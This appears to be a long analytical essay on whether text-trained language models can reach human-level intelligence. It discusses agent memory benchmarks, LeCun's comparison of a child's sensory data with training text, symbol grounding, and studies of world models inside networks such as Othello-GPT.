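*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an agent gains from what it saved earlier. Each of its 26 scenarios is a sequence of tasks in separate sessions, with the context cleared between them. A later task depends on something from an earlier one, such as a preference or a procedure, without repeating it. The researchers ran these tasks with and without access to the saved material, keeping the model, prompt, tools and grading the same.

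All seven models did better with access. GPT-5.4 gained the most, from 0.51 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows its scores by type of task and the range of gains for all seven models.

| What the later task needed | GPT-5.4 without saved material | GPT-5.4 with it | Gain, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact or preference | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| A procedure with several steps | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.03 to 0.19 |
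| Looking up stored information unprompted | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Replacing an outdated note | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.12 to 0.36 |

Three models scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, with tools than without them. In figures that R&D World (2026) collected from the developers' documents, GPT-5.5 rose from 41.4% without tools to 52.2% with them, Claude Opus 4.8 from 49.8% to 57.9%, and Claude Mythos 5 from 59.0% to 64.5%. For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, the summary page *Humanity's Last Exam* lists web search, code and up to 3 million tokens of work with regular summaries under "with tools", so the gain could come from any of these.

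*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) studied agents that work with images and found that tools did not consistently improve their accuracy. Many tool calls only confirmed what the model had already worked out, and on several benchmarks a model that reasoned in text alone did as well or better.

### Notes that mislead

Gains on procedures in PAST-Bench were small partly because agents often completed a procedure but left it buried in the transcript or scattered over several similar notes, so a later session had nothing clear to follow. Agents also sometimes recorded a correction and then read the old version in the next session. Saved notes can lose details too. In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026), a size limit cut off 503 of 732 saved memories.

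Even an accurate note may not give the model a skill, just as a written rule about balance doesn't teach anyone to ride a bicycle. A model may also fail to identify what it should write down. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* describes Claude Opus repeatedly misjudging when an effect called "doom" would kill an enemy. Claude sometimes wrote that it was confused, but never recorded this in its notes or set up a test. It played noticeably better with a character from the original game, which people had discussed online for years. These are one person's observations, and notes can help in this game. The Decoder reports that agents with a memory that updated between games reached difficulty levels 6 to 8, while those without one stalled at levels 2 to 4.

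A wrong note can be worse than a missing one because an agent that acts on it may collect records that seem to confirm it. Suppose a household robot fails to find a mug in one drawer and writes down that mugs are never in drawers. It stops looking in drawers, so its later records show mugs only in other places. Even if someone deletes the note, the robot may infer the same thing again from those records. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction.

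In an alternative method, the agent keeps the raw records of its attempts, uses them to write advice for each new task, and then discards the advice. On simulated household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time with this method. When it stored the advice for reuse, it succeeded 26.7% of the time, about the same as an agent with no memory (29.3%). The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next lost much less from storing advice, falling from 96.0% to 92.7%. The accountancy assistant would therefore benefit from keeping Monday's full record as well as its note.

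### The patch objection

A sceptic can accept all the successes and still call tools and notes a patch. Stated exactly, the objection is:

1. Tools and notes change only the text that the model receives.
2. They do not train the model, so its weights stay as they were.
3. Whatever the model could not do by itself before, it still cannot do by itself.

Conclusion: the improvement belongs to the larger system and doesn't show that the language model has overcome its limits.

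This is true of a model in use, and it matters if the question is what next-token prediction can achieve alone. But the benefit of a tool also depends on the weights. Anthropic reports that saved notes improved Claude Fable 5's play in Slay the Spire three times as much as they improved Opus 4.8's. Developers also train models to use tools, as Lin and Xu did, which changes the weights. The objection supports the abandonment reading least, because if a language model with tools could do everything a person can, it would be odd to call the model a dead end for needing them.

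People use tools to think too. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) give the example of long multiplication, which people do partly in their heads and partly with pen and paper. They also imagine two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga.

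They also consider an objection similar to the patch objection, that real thinking happens in the part we can take anywhere and the rest is an "add-on extra". They reply that what matters is whether the resource is reliably there when needed. By this standard, an agent's notes could count as its memory.

Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case that we can use to test the comparison. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he trusts it automatically, and he consciously accepted it when he wrote it down, though they are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. An agent's files are usually easy to reach, but Xue and colleagues found agents that acted without consulting them. Wang and colleagues' results show that automatically trusting a bad note can hurt an agent. That alone doesn't make the agent's case different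 from Otto's, since he would also go to the wrong street if his notebook had the wrong address.

The comparison does not hold for learning. Clark and Chalmers note that a brain develops around the aids a person uses. A bookkeeper who works with the same ledger for a year may learn to spot a suspicious entry at a glance. The assistant can add a hundred pages to its notes in that time, but its network stays the same unless someone trains it. The example of Otto's notebook is a good answer to the claim that external notes can't be memory, but it doesn't address the complaint that the model itself has stopped learning.

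### Acting without predicting

In an April 2026 lecture at Brown, LeCun said that almost no agents can predict the outcome of their actions, according to Brown University, which quotes him calling this "a very bad way to produce an action" and possibly dangerous. In his slides for the lecture, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), he also asked why agents need enormous numbers of examples to imitate, or massive simulation, to learn.

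In software, an agent can often try an action in a sandbox instead of predicting its result. A sandbox is an isolated copy of a system, so mistakes there do no outside harm. It returns the actual next state, which is better than a prediction as long as the copy behaves like the original. Kambhampati and colleagues would caution against calling this planning, since they warned in 2024 that people confuse acting with planning and that some apparent planning successes came from forgiving environments.

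A sandbox helps less when an agent has to email a real customer or pay a real supplier. Xue and colleagues report that agents sometimes took irreversible actions before checking stored information they needed. They tried a gate that made the agent consult its notes first. With the model MiniMax-M2.7, the gate raised the score on tasks that required a lookup from 0.71 to 0.78, but lowered the average across all four task types from 0.66 to 0.55. The gate also gives the agent no information about what will happen after it acts.

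Engineers can make some of these actions safer by delaying a payment or keeping a backup of a deleted file. Where they can't, LeCun is right that an agent needs to predict the consequences, but that doesn't show a language model can't predict them. In the Slay the Spire games, Opus did predict what "doom" would do, but its predictions were sometimes wrong, and it never used the mistakes to correct its understanding.

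## Text compared with a child's senses

Premise 3 of LeCun's argument is that text carries too little information for a network to learn how the world works from it. He supports this by comparing the amount of text a language model trains on with the amount of data that reaches a child's eyes by the age of four. He explained the calculation on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 and repeated it with very different numbers in his September 2025 slides.

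### The sum in 2024 and 2025

By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. LeCun multiplies this time by the data rate of the optic nerves to get the child's total. For the model, he multiplies the number of training tokens by the bytes it takes to store each one. (A terabyte, or TB, is a trillion bytes.)

| | March 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
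| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
| Storage per token | 2 bytes | 3 bytes |
| Total text | 20 TB | 90 TB |
| Data rate through the eyes | 20 MB per second | 2 MB per second |
| Total through the eyes by age four | 1,150 TB | 115 TB |
| Eyes divided by text | 58 | 1.3 |

LeCun rounds the child's total to 1,000 TB in his earlier estimate and 110 TB in his later one, so by his figures the ratio fell from 50 to about 1.2. Larger training sets and more bytes per token account for a factor of 4.5 in that drop. The rest comes from his estimate of how much data the eyes send to the brain, which he cut to a tenth of its earlier value.

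LeCun's 2025 estimate is probably better than his 2024 one. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a forum post written soon after the podcast, had already questioned the figure of 20 megabytes a second and cited an estimate of about 2 megabytes. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister give figures in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that allow another check. A nerve impulse carries about 2 bits, and each optic nerve has about a million fibres. At LeCun's 2025 rate of one byte per fibre per second, each fibre would carry four impulses a second, and at his 2024 rate it would carry 40. Zheng and Meister give 50 as the average under particularly strong stimulation. A child's eyes don't receive such stimulation all day, so 40 is probably too high for an all-day average.

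LeCun still concludes in the slides that a four-year-old has seen more data than a language model, but a training set a third larger would reverse the result. By November 2026 he put both totals at about 100 TB, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). He drew much the same conclusion from these roughly equal totals as from the ratio of 50, saying that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

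The similar amounts of data don't show that there is too little text, but LeCun has two other arguments. The first is that text is in shorter supply than video. He says that 20 to 30 trillion tokens is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet, whereas people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes. The second is that the kind of data may matter more than the amount, because from similar amounts of data a language model learns to write legal memoranda and a child learns to pour milk without spilling it. That is plausible, but the similarity in amounts doesn't support it, and the difference in skills could also come from differences in how the model and the child learn.

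### Which bits to count

Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may be worth more than a byte of vision. LeCun replied mainly with a different point, that intelligence has to be grounded in some reality. The objection matters because "data" can mean the raw signal, what remains after removing redundancy, or the part useful for a task.

Video shows how much the first two can differ. A high-definition picture has about 2 million pixels. At three bytes per pixel and 30 pictures per second, that makes 1.5 billion bits a second, but YouTube recommends uploading such video at about 8 million bits a second. Compression mostly stores what changes from one picture to the next, and it drops detail that viewers won't miss. A child's view is repetitive too. At LeCun's 2025 rate, a baby who stares at the ceiling for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes, as much as the text of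 about 7,000 long novels.

Text is also redundant, because readers can guess much of what comes next. Zheng and Meister use the classic estimate that English carries about 1 bit per character. At five characters per word, the 20 trillion words in LeCun's 2025 calculation would come to 12.5 TB instead of 90 TB.

To measure the useful part, Zheng and Meister count the different actions a person could choose between in a given time. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which at 1 bit per character is 10 bits a second. They ignore how hard the typist hits the keys, because that doesn't change the text. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion takes in 65 bits, or 12 a second. Their other examples, from memory contests to video games, range from about 5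 to 50 bits a second.

The child's total therefore depends enormously on where one measures it:

| Point of measurement | Bits per second | Total by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Light-sensitive cone cells of both eyes | 3.2 billion | 23,000 TB |
| Both optic nerves (LeCun, 2025) | 16 million | 115 TB |
| High-definition video at YouTube's recommended upload rate, for comparison | 8 million | 58 TB |
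| Behaviour | 10 | 0.00007 TB (72 megabytes) |

The figure in the first row is about 250 times the 90 TB of text, and the figure in the last row is less than a millionth of it. LeCun has no obvious reason to measure at the optic nerve, after the retina has compressed the signal. His theory of learning even gives him a reason not to. He told Manyika that identifying the useful information and eliminating what one can't predict is "at the root of intelligence" (LeCun and Manyika). If so, a good learner would discard most of the 115 TB.

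The figure of 10 bits a second has critics as well. Meister argues in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that slow fingers don't explain the typist's rate, because perception alone runs at about the same rate, as the cube example suggests. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who found Zheng and Meister's argument convincing for conscious tasks, has a better objection. He told The New York Times (2024) that they leave out the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including these signals would give a "vastly higher bit rate".

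Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that when someone solves a cube, the 10 bits cover the few choices per second about which face to turn, but not the finger placement, grip and corrections by touch that each turn also takes. This omission is serious here because LeCun's favourite examples, driving a car and filling a dishwasher, consist largely of this kind of physical control.

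Zheng and Meister consider whether people learn a great deal from images without noticing. They discuss an experiment that raised kittens among vertical stripes, so that the edges the kittens saw covered a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180. Learning this change takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But that calculation assumes a visual system that already represents the angle of an edge and only has to adjust the range. A network that starts from random weights must first learn to detect edges. Zheng and Meister's answer works for kittens because their ability to detect edges comes from evolution, so it doesn't show how much visual data a machine would need.

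### Growing up without sight

People born blind receive none of the visual data in LeCun's estimate, yet they become lawyers, musicians and mathematicians. Human-level intelligence therefore can't require a hundred terabytes of visual input.

The *Highlights* post quotes LeCun as saying, of four-year-olds in general, that touch has a similar bandwidth to vision and that hearing has a little less. This could serve as an answer, since it implies that a blind child still takes in perhaps two thirds of what a sighted child does, and a deafblind child about one third. But he then said that babies learn mostly by observation in their first few months, which fits badly with this answer because touch reveals little about anything out of reach.

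The reply also weakens the case for counting bytes. If volume were decisive, blindness, which removes a third of it, should have a large effect on general intelligence, and it doesn't. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, took a university degree and wrote books. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers cautions against reading too much into her case, because she still had touch, smell, taste and the bodily senses, and she wasn't born deafblind. He knows of nobody who has lacked every sense from birth, and thinks such a person would very probably never learn to think.

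The human evidence therefore supports a weaker form of premise 3. People seem to need some sensory contact with the world, but they don't need sight or any particular number of bytes. Even this need may not carry over from human development to machines.

### Far fewer words

The comparison looks very different if one counts only words. A child who was spoken to at 160 words a minute, a comfortable pace for a lecture, during every waking minute of its first four years would hear about 154 million words. The 20 trillion words in LeCun's 2025 calculation are 130,000 times as many. Real children can hold a conversation by age four after hearing only a fraction of those 154 million words, so the true ratio is probably above a million.

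LeCun's explanation is that the senses supply what the words leave out. Another is that children learn more from each word, because their brains start with useful structure or use a better learning method. Blind children learn to talk without seeing what people are talking about, which is evidence against LeCun's explanation, at least for sight. Zheng and Meister calculate that the human genome could specify at most about 0.8 gigabytes of inborn structure. That is far less than a training set contains, but 11 times what a child could absorb by age four at 10 bits a second.

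If the difference is in learning efficiency, it isn't specific to text or to writing one token at a time. In his slides, LeCun says that machine learning in general compares badly with people and animals, and that reinforcement learning needs "insane amounts of trials". This complaint is harder to answer than the arithmetic comparing text with a child's senses. It also matches the standard he set in his interview with Gamble, which was solving new problems without training for them.

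Researchers can investigate the question by training a network on what a child saw and heard. In 2024, Vong and colleagues did this with 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at various times between the ages of six months and two years. They used contrastive learning, which trains a network to distinguish pictures paired with the words spoken at that moment from mismatched pairs. Given a word and four pictures, the network picked the matching picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

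Those 61 hours are less than half a percent of a four-year-old's waking life, so it takes little experience to connect some words with things. But the test covered only about two dozen everyday categories, such as "ball" and "car", and no grammar. More recently, *Making Sense of Touch from the Child's View for Contrastive Learning* (Whitton, 2026) also studies touch.

We can't learn from such a network whether pictures make learning language itself more efficient, because that requires comparing similar models trained with and without pictures. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas made this comparison in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023). Pictures helped the models learn what words mean, but almost only when there was little text, and the benefit sometimes disappeared when the models could also learn from the surrounding words. This is roughly what one would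 expect if models learn much of the same thing from pictures and text. The result gives LeCun some support when the amount of language is small, like a child's, but the benefit was far too small to explain a ratio of a million.

### Whether words need senses to mean anything

Some critics go beyond the question of how much a network can learn from text and claim that without senses, a system's words mean nothing to it. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. His example was someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more unfamiliar symbols, never to the things they refer to.

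In *Language Writ Large*, a published conversation with ChatGPT, Harnad separates direct grounding of words, through the senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through language. He doesn't require direct grounding for every word, since a person who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description. But some words must be grounded directly before others can be learned this way, and a model trained only on text has none. Harnad therefore distinguishes a machine that matches people in written conversation from one that can also see, handle and act on the things it talks about.

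Harnad's second reason for denying that language models understand is that understanding feels like something. This reason is independent of the first, because a robot could connect its words to objects and still feel nothing. He admits that nobody knows why a machine would need feelings to do everything people do. LeCun's argument concerns what the machines can do, so it requires only the first reason.

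Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable and learns to predict how each person replies, although it has never seen anything the messages describe. Eventually it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk well, but when the other person asks for help using some sticks to fight off a bear, it can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a demanding enough test, because it "lacks the ability to connect its utterances to the world".

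The story is persuasive partly because the octopus has so little information. It has read only the messages of two people, who may never have mentioned bears. A language model is trained on what millions of people wrote about bears, sticks and spears, and any current chatbot can suggest a sensible way to fend off a bear with sticks. Bender and Koller could reply that the chatbot is relying on other people's knowledge. But then the bear question no longer tests understanding, and they need an argument that good answers aren't enough to show it.

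Browning and LeCun similarly argued in their 2022 essay *AI and the Limits of Language* that language models have no lasting world to experience, so "their knowledge begins and ends with more words". Both defended the need for senses at the 2023 debate in New York, alongside the psychologist Brenden Lake, who later worked on the head-camera study with Vong. NYU lists Chalmers, Ellie Pavlick and Gary Lupyan as their opponents.

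### Chalmers's case for thought without senses

Chalmers states the critics' argument in two premises:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.

Conclusion: language models lack genuine thought.

The first premise is doubtful because text input may itself count as a kind of sense, and because many models now take in images. Chalmers's main target is the second, however, and his case against it goes roughly as follows:

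1. We can conceive of a "pure thinker", a being that has never had senses or mental images but judges, for instance, that one plus one is two.
2. What we can conceive of in this way is possible, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.
3. The reasons that philosophers and psychologists have offered don't rule out pure thinkers.

Conclusion: thought without senses is possible.

Chalmers focuses mainly on step 3. Theorists have proposed that thought consists partly of sensory experience, of relations to the environment, or of processes in the body. He finds each proposal plausible for some thoughts but not for all. The concept "red" surely depends partly on seeing red, but the concept "two" doesn't seem to depend on any particular sense. The proposals would rule out a pure thinker only if they held for every thought, and he finds little evidence that they do, even in people.

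Step 2 is easier to attack, because we sometimes seem to conceive of things that turn out to be impossible. A person who knows no chemistry can imagine water without hydrogen. Scientists might likewise discover that all thinking depends on some hidden process that requires senses. Chalmers allows for this and calls his arguments far from conclusive. But he adds that a machine that did everything else that thinking involves would be on a par with us, even if we reserved the word "thinking" for ourselves. That seems right for the question of human-level ability.

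Chalmers concedes that a being without senses couldn't fully grasp redness or pain, or know how to ride a bicycle, and that perhaps it could grasp space only as mathematics. A being with language would have fewer gaps, because words connect it to things through the people who use them. Most of us can think about Barack Obama without having met him, because his name reached us through a chain of speakers and writers that began with people who had met him. Chalmers sees no reason why a language model couldn't refer to Obama in the same way, if it can refer to anything.

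Critics can also argue that text doesn't determine what it is about. In his slides *Can Large Language Models Think?*, Chalmers (2023) agrees that text doesn't logically entail its meaning, but points out that sensory experience doesn't entail the existence of an external world either. We believe in the world because it explains our experience, and a model could form hypotheses about the world because they explain its text. His example is a large collection of questions and answers about the New York subway, such as how to get from 8th Street to City Hall. The simplest way to predict all the answers is to work out how the stations connect. Experiments on the internal workings of networks are needed to find out whether they do this in practice.

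Chalmers argues only that a lack of senses doesn't rule out thought, not that existing models think. Much of premise 3 is unaffected, because LeCun can give up the claim that thought needs senses and still hold that human-level AI needs them. If human-level AI includes physical skills, Chalmers nearly agrees with him, given the concession about the bicycle. If it means written work, the two disagree, because Chalmers (2023) argues in *Do Language Models Require Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* that models don't need senses to perform well enough on cognitive tasks.

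LeCun himself told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that a simulated one would do. An AI agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message is interacting with an environment that responds to its actions. By LeCun's standard, this should count as some grounding, though in software rather than the physical world.

### Colour, shape and movement from words alone

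Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how much perceptual knowledge text contains by comparing people's and language models' ratings of about 4,400 words. The ratings covered, for example, how pleasant a thing is, how much people experience it by sight or smell, and how much they use their hands or feet for it. The models' ratings were closest to people's on scales that have little to do with the senses, less close on sensory scales, and least close on scales about movement. Models that had also trained on images came closer to people on the visual scales.

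LeCun would predict this order, and the result for images suggests that at least some of the gap comes from missing data. These results are weaker evidence about what the models can do, because a model might misjudge how much people use their feet for an action and still describe the action correctly.

Earlier studies were more favourable to text. Chalmers cites work from 2021 to 2023 by Pavlick and others, which found that language models arrange colours and spatial directions internally in nearly the same way as models trained on images. For example, both might place orange between red and yellow. He also reports that adapting a text-trained network to control physical actions took surprisingly little extra training. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on school and professional examinations in 2023, the versions with and without vision scored about the same.

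Chalmers explains such results by saying that text contains a great deal of other people's sensory experience. Somebody had to see a lemon before anyone could write that it is yellow. He also observes that one can write out an image file as numbers and give it to a language model as text. Text can therefore carry any kind of information in principle, but in practice it is limited to what people write down, and they rarely record details such as how a full glass tilts as they carry it upstairs.

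Blind people have to learn how things look from what others say and what they can work out. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked adults blind from birth to sort animals by shape, size, skin texture and colour. They largely agreed with sighted people about everything except colour. This would be surprising if they had learned by remembering descriptions, because sighted people find colour the easiest of these features to put into words. Their errors suggested that they had reasoned from the kind of animal each one was, for instance that a bat has the texture of a mammal and the shape of a bird.

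In a 2021 follow-up on colour, blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow. But they understood equally well that two bananas or two stop signs probably share a colour, while two cars may not, and they applied the same reasoning to invented objects. A language model could easily show the opposite pattern, recalling particular colours better than it reasons about them, since "yellow" and "banana" often occur together in text. Questions about invented objects are therefore a better test of what a model has learned about colour than questions about fruit.

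## World models inside networks trained on text

LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a machine can probably build a world model by learning to predict, but "most probably" not by learning to predict words. Researchers have looked for world models inside networks that learned only from sequences of symbols, and their results seem to conflict. The disagreement is partly about the networks and partly about what counts as a world model.

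### Two senses of the term

In the strict sense, a world model is a function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, as f does in LeCun's planner. The state only needs to include what matters for choosing actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) allows for chance by defining a world model as any estimate of the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, as long as the estimate's error stays within a known limit.

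In the loose sense, a world model is any internal representation of facts about the world, such as where cities are or which pieces are on a board. A printed street map is a world model in this sense, but it meets the strict definition only when combined with a rule for working out where a left turn leads. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for video generators and learned simulators.

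The Decoder reports a debate in which the two sides argued about different abilities. Adam Brown, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed to circuits for mathematics that networks develop without anyone programming them. LeCun pointed to the models' lack of physical understanding and the absence of robots that can fill a dishwasher. Both can be right, because a model can have a good deal of internal structure, including circuits for arithmetic, and still be wrong about how a plate falls.

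### A board inside Othello-GPT

The classic evidence for an internal map comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly give the colours on the board.

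In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million random legal games of Othello. Each token stood for the square where a player had put a disc. The network never saw the board, the rules or the colours, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings still had an error rate of only 0.02% on ordinary games.

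They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while reading the moves. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes of an untrained network.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also intervened. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, let the network continue, and compared its top predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach.

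*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an analogy in which something overhears your board games and calls out legal moves, and you then find a grid of two kinds of seeds that matches your current board. Probing a network is like finding the seeds, and intervening on it is like moving a seed and hearing a different call.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that the network encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. A probe that only takes weighted sums of the activations can recover the board in this form, and simple vector arithmetic can change the network's moves.

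The Othello experiment refutes the claim that next-token training can produce only surface statistics, but not LeCun's claim that text contains too little information about the physical world. The moves in Othello completely determine the board, whereas a written account of a car crash leaves out most of the physical details.

### General rules or many special cases

Othello-GPT also contains parts of a world model in the strict sense, because keeping track of the board means computing the next state (the new board) from the current state and an action (the move). *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron, found in earlier work, that responds when someone has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron then helps to mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

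But this rule covers only one line of squares, and the earlier researchers called the whole system "a bag of heuristics". Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. In one layer, short if-then rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. Switching off the neurons for one pattern mainly affected moves that were legal because of that pattern but seldom eliminated them, so the network must have other ways of finding those moves.

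Predicting further ahead is harder for these networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, fewer than 0.1% of the models' next moves were illegal. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, compared with the 0.2% or so expected if each move had an independent 0.1% chance of being illegal.

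*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), the latest re-examination of Othello-GPT, measured the total probability the network gives to illegal moves. It is low for most of the game and rises to about 7% by move 58. Probes of the network's activations could also separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of violation, such as playing on an occupied square. The network therefore mostly follows the rules, and its activations often indicate when a move breaks them.

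A complete set of special cases would give the same predictions as a general rule. The predictions can differ only where the set has gaps, and ordinary tests may miss those gaps.

### Good routes from an incoherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues looked for such gaps using taxi rides in Manhattan. They turned each ride into a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east", then trained networks to predict the next direction. The true world model is a street map with 4,580 intersections. They trained one network on the shortest routes and another on random ones. For new pairs of starting points and destinations, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

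The researchers then tested whether a network allowed the same continuations after two routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. The legal continuations are the same in both cases, so a network with a coherent map should pass this test. The table compares the results with ordinary measures of success and with results on routes where the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones.

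| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Same continuations allowed after two routes to one place | 10% | 50% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% of turns replaced | 0% | 97% |

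Vafa and colleagues also took the network trained on random routes and reconstructed the street map that its own routes implied. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass above others. A few errors in an otherwise correct map couldn't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to true routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map looked much more like Manhattan.

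This is good evidence against a coherent map, but the table also shows that a network with an incoherent map can still be robust, since the network behind the impossible map coped very well with detours. The test of continuations is also strict, because it counts a turn as allowed even if the network gives it a probability of just over 1% and so would rarely take it. The variety of the training routes seems to have mattered a great deal. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games did well on their tests and one trained on championship games did badly.

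"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (Vafa et al., 2024) uses a simplified game of Connect Four to explain why good predictions are weak evidence of a good world model. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. A program would need the right world model to predict the legal next moves perfectly, but it can predict them almost perfectly without a model that is even close to right. This is possible because two different positions can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before their legal moves differ.

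### Orbits without Newton's law

A network might have the right model but fail to use it on a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then gave it some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and trained it further to predict the rest. Newton's law gives this force as

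F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got nonsense, and a different formula for each sample of solar systems. A simple method that received the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law from the same data.

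Vafa and colleagues supplied two known force values from each test orbit, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. This allowed for the objection that no network could work out the force from an orbit, because an orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass.

In the same study, researchers took networks trained on Othello moves and retrained them to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real ones, as if the networks had kept only what they needed to predict the next token. This is compatible with the accuracy of Li and colleagues' probes, because at an error rate of 1.7% per square, all 64 squares would be right only about a third of the time if errors were independent. Even a partial board was still useful. A transformer trained on Othello moves learned to tell which colour had more discs with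 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the same network without that training.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. To an untrained network, neighbouring intervals are as unrelated as distant ones. Even after training, the tokens gave only a rough idea of position, so the network couldn't measure the distances it needed to calculate gravitational force.

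Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead. At first, small errors grew until planets fell into the sun or flew away, which is the drift LeCun warns about. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely prevented this. They then varied how many past positions the network could see and used probes to look for two kinds of quantity. A score of 1 means the probe recovers the quantity perfectly.

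| Positions visible | Size and shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

When given a long history of positions, the network learned something like Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and when given only two, it learned something like Newton's law. The Kepler-like network made better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise. These experiments show that a network can have a model without having learned Newton's law, but they used simpler data, so they don't prove that Vafa and colleagues' network had fitted ellipses.

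Whether an ellipse is good enough depends on what "world model" means. An ellipse can be used to predict where an undisturbed planet will go, but not what happens if a spacecraft fires its engine. A strict world model has to predict the effects of actions, and neither group's data contained any.

### Why a capable agent must have a model

Richens and colleagues proved that any agent good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned a world model in the strict sense. Their proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes, and the agent must push it 100 times. Before it starts, the agent presses a red or a green button. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it presses green, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A competent agent presses green when k is 50 and red when k is 90. An observer who varies k will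 see the agent switch at around 70, and can infer the probability of 0.7 from its choices alone.

Let n be the largest number of subgoals in a sequence the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error in the extracted probability is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for 51 subgoals and 0.01 for 5,001. The limit is not very informative about rare events, since an error of 0.01 is 100 times the probability of something that happens once in 10,000 attempts. This method extracts nothing from an agent that is good only at goals it must reach with its next action.

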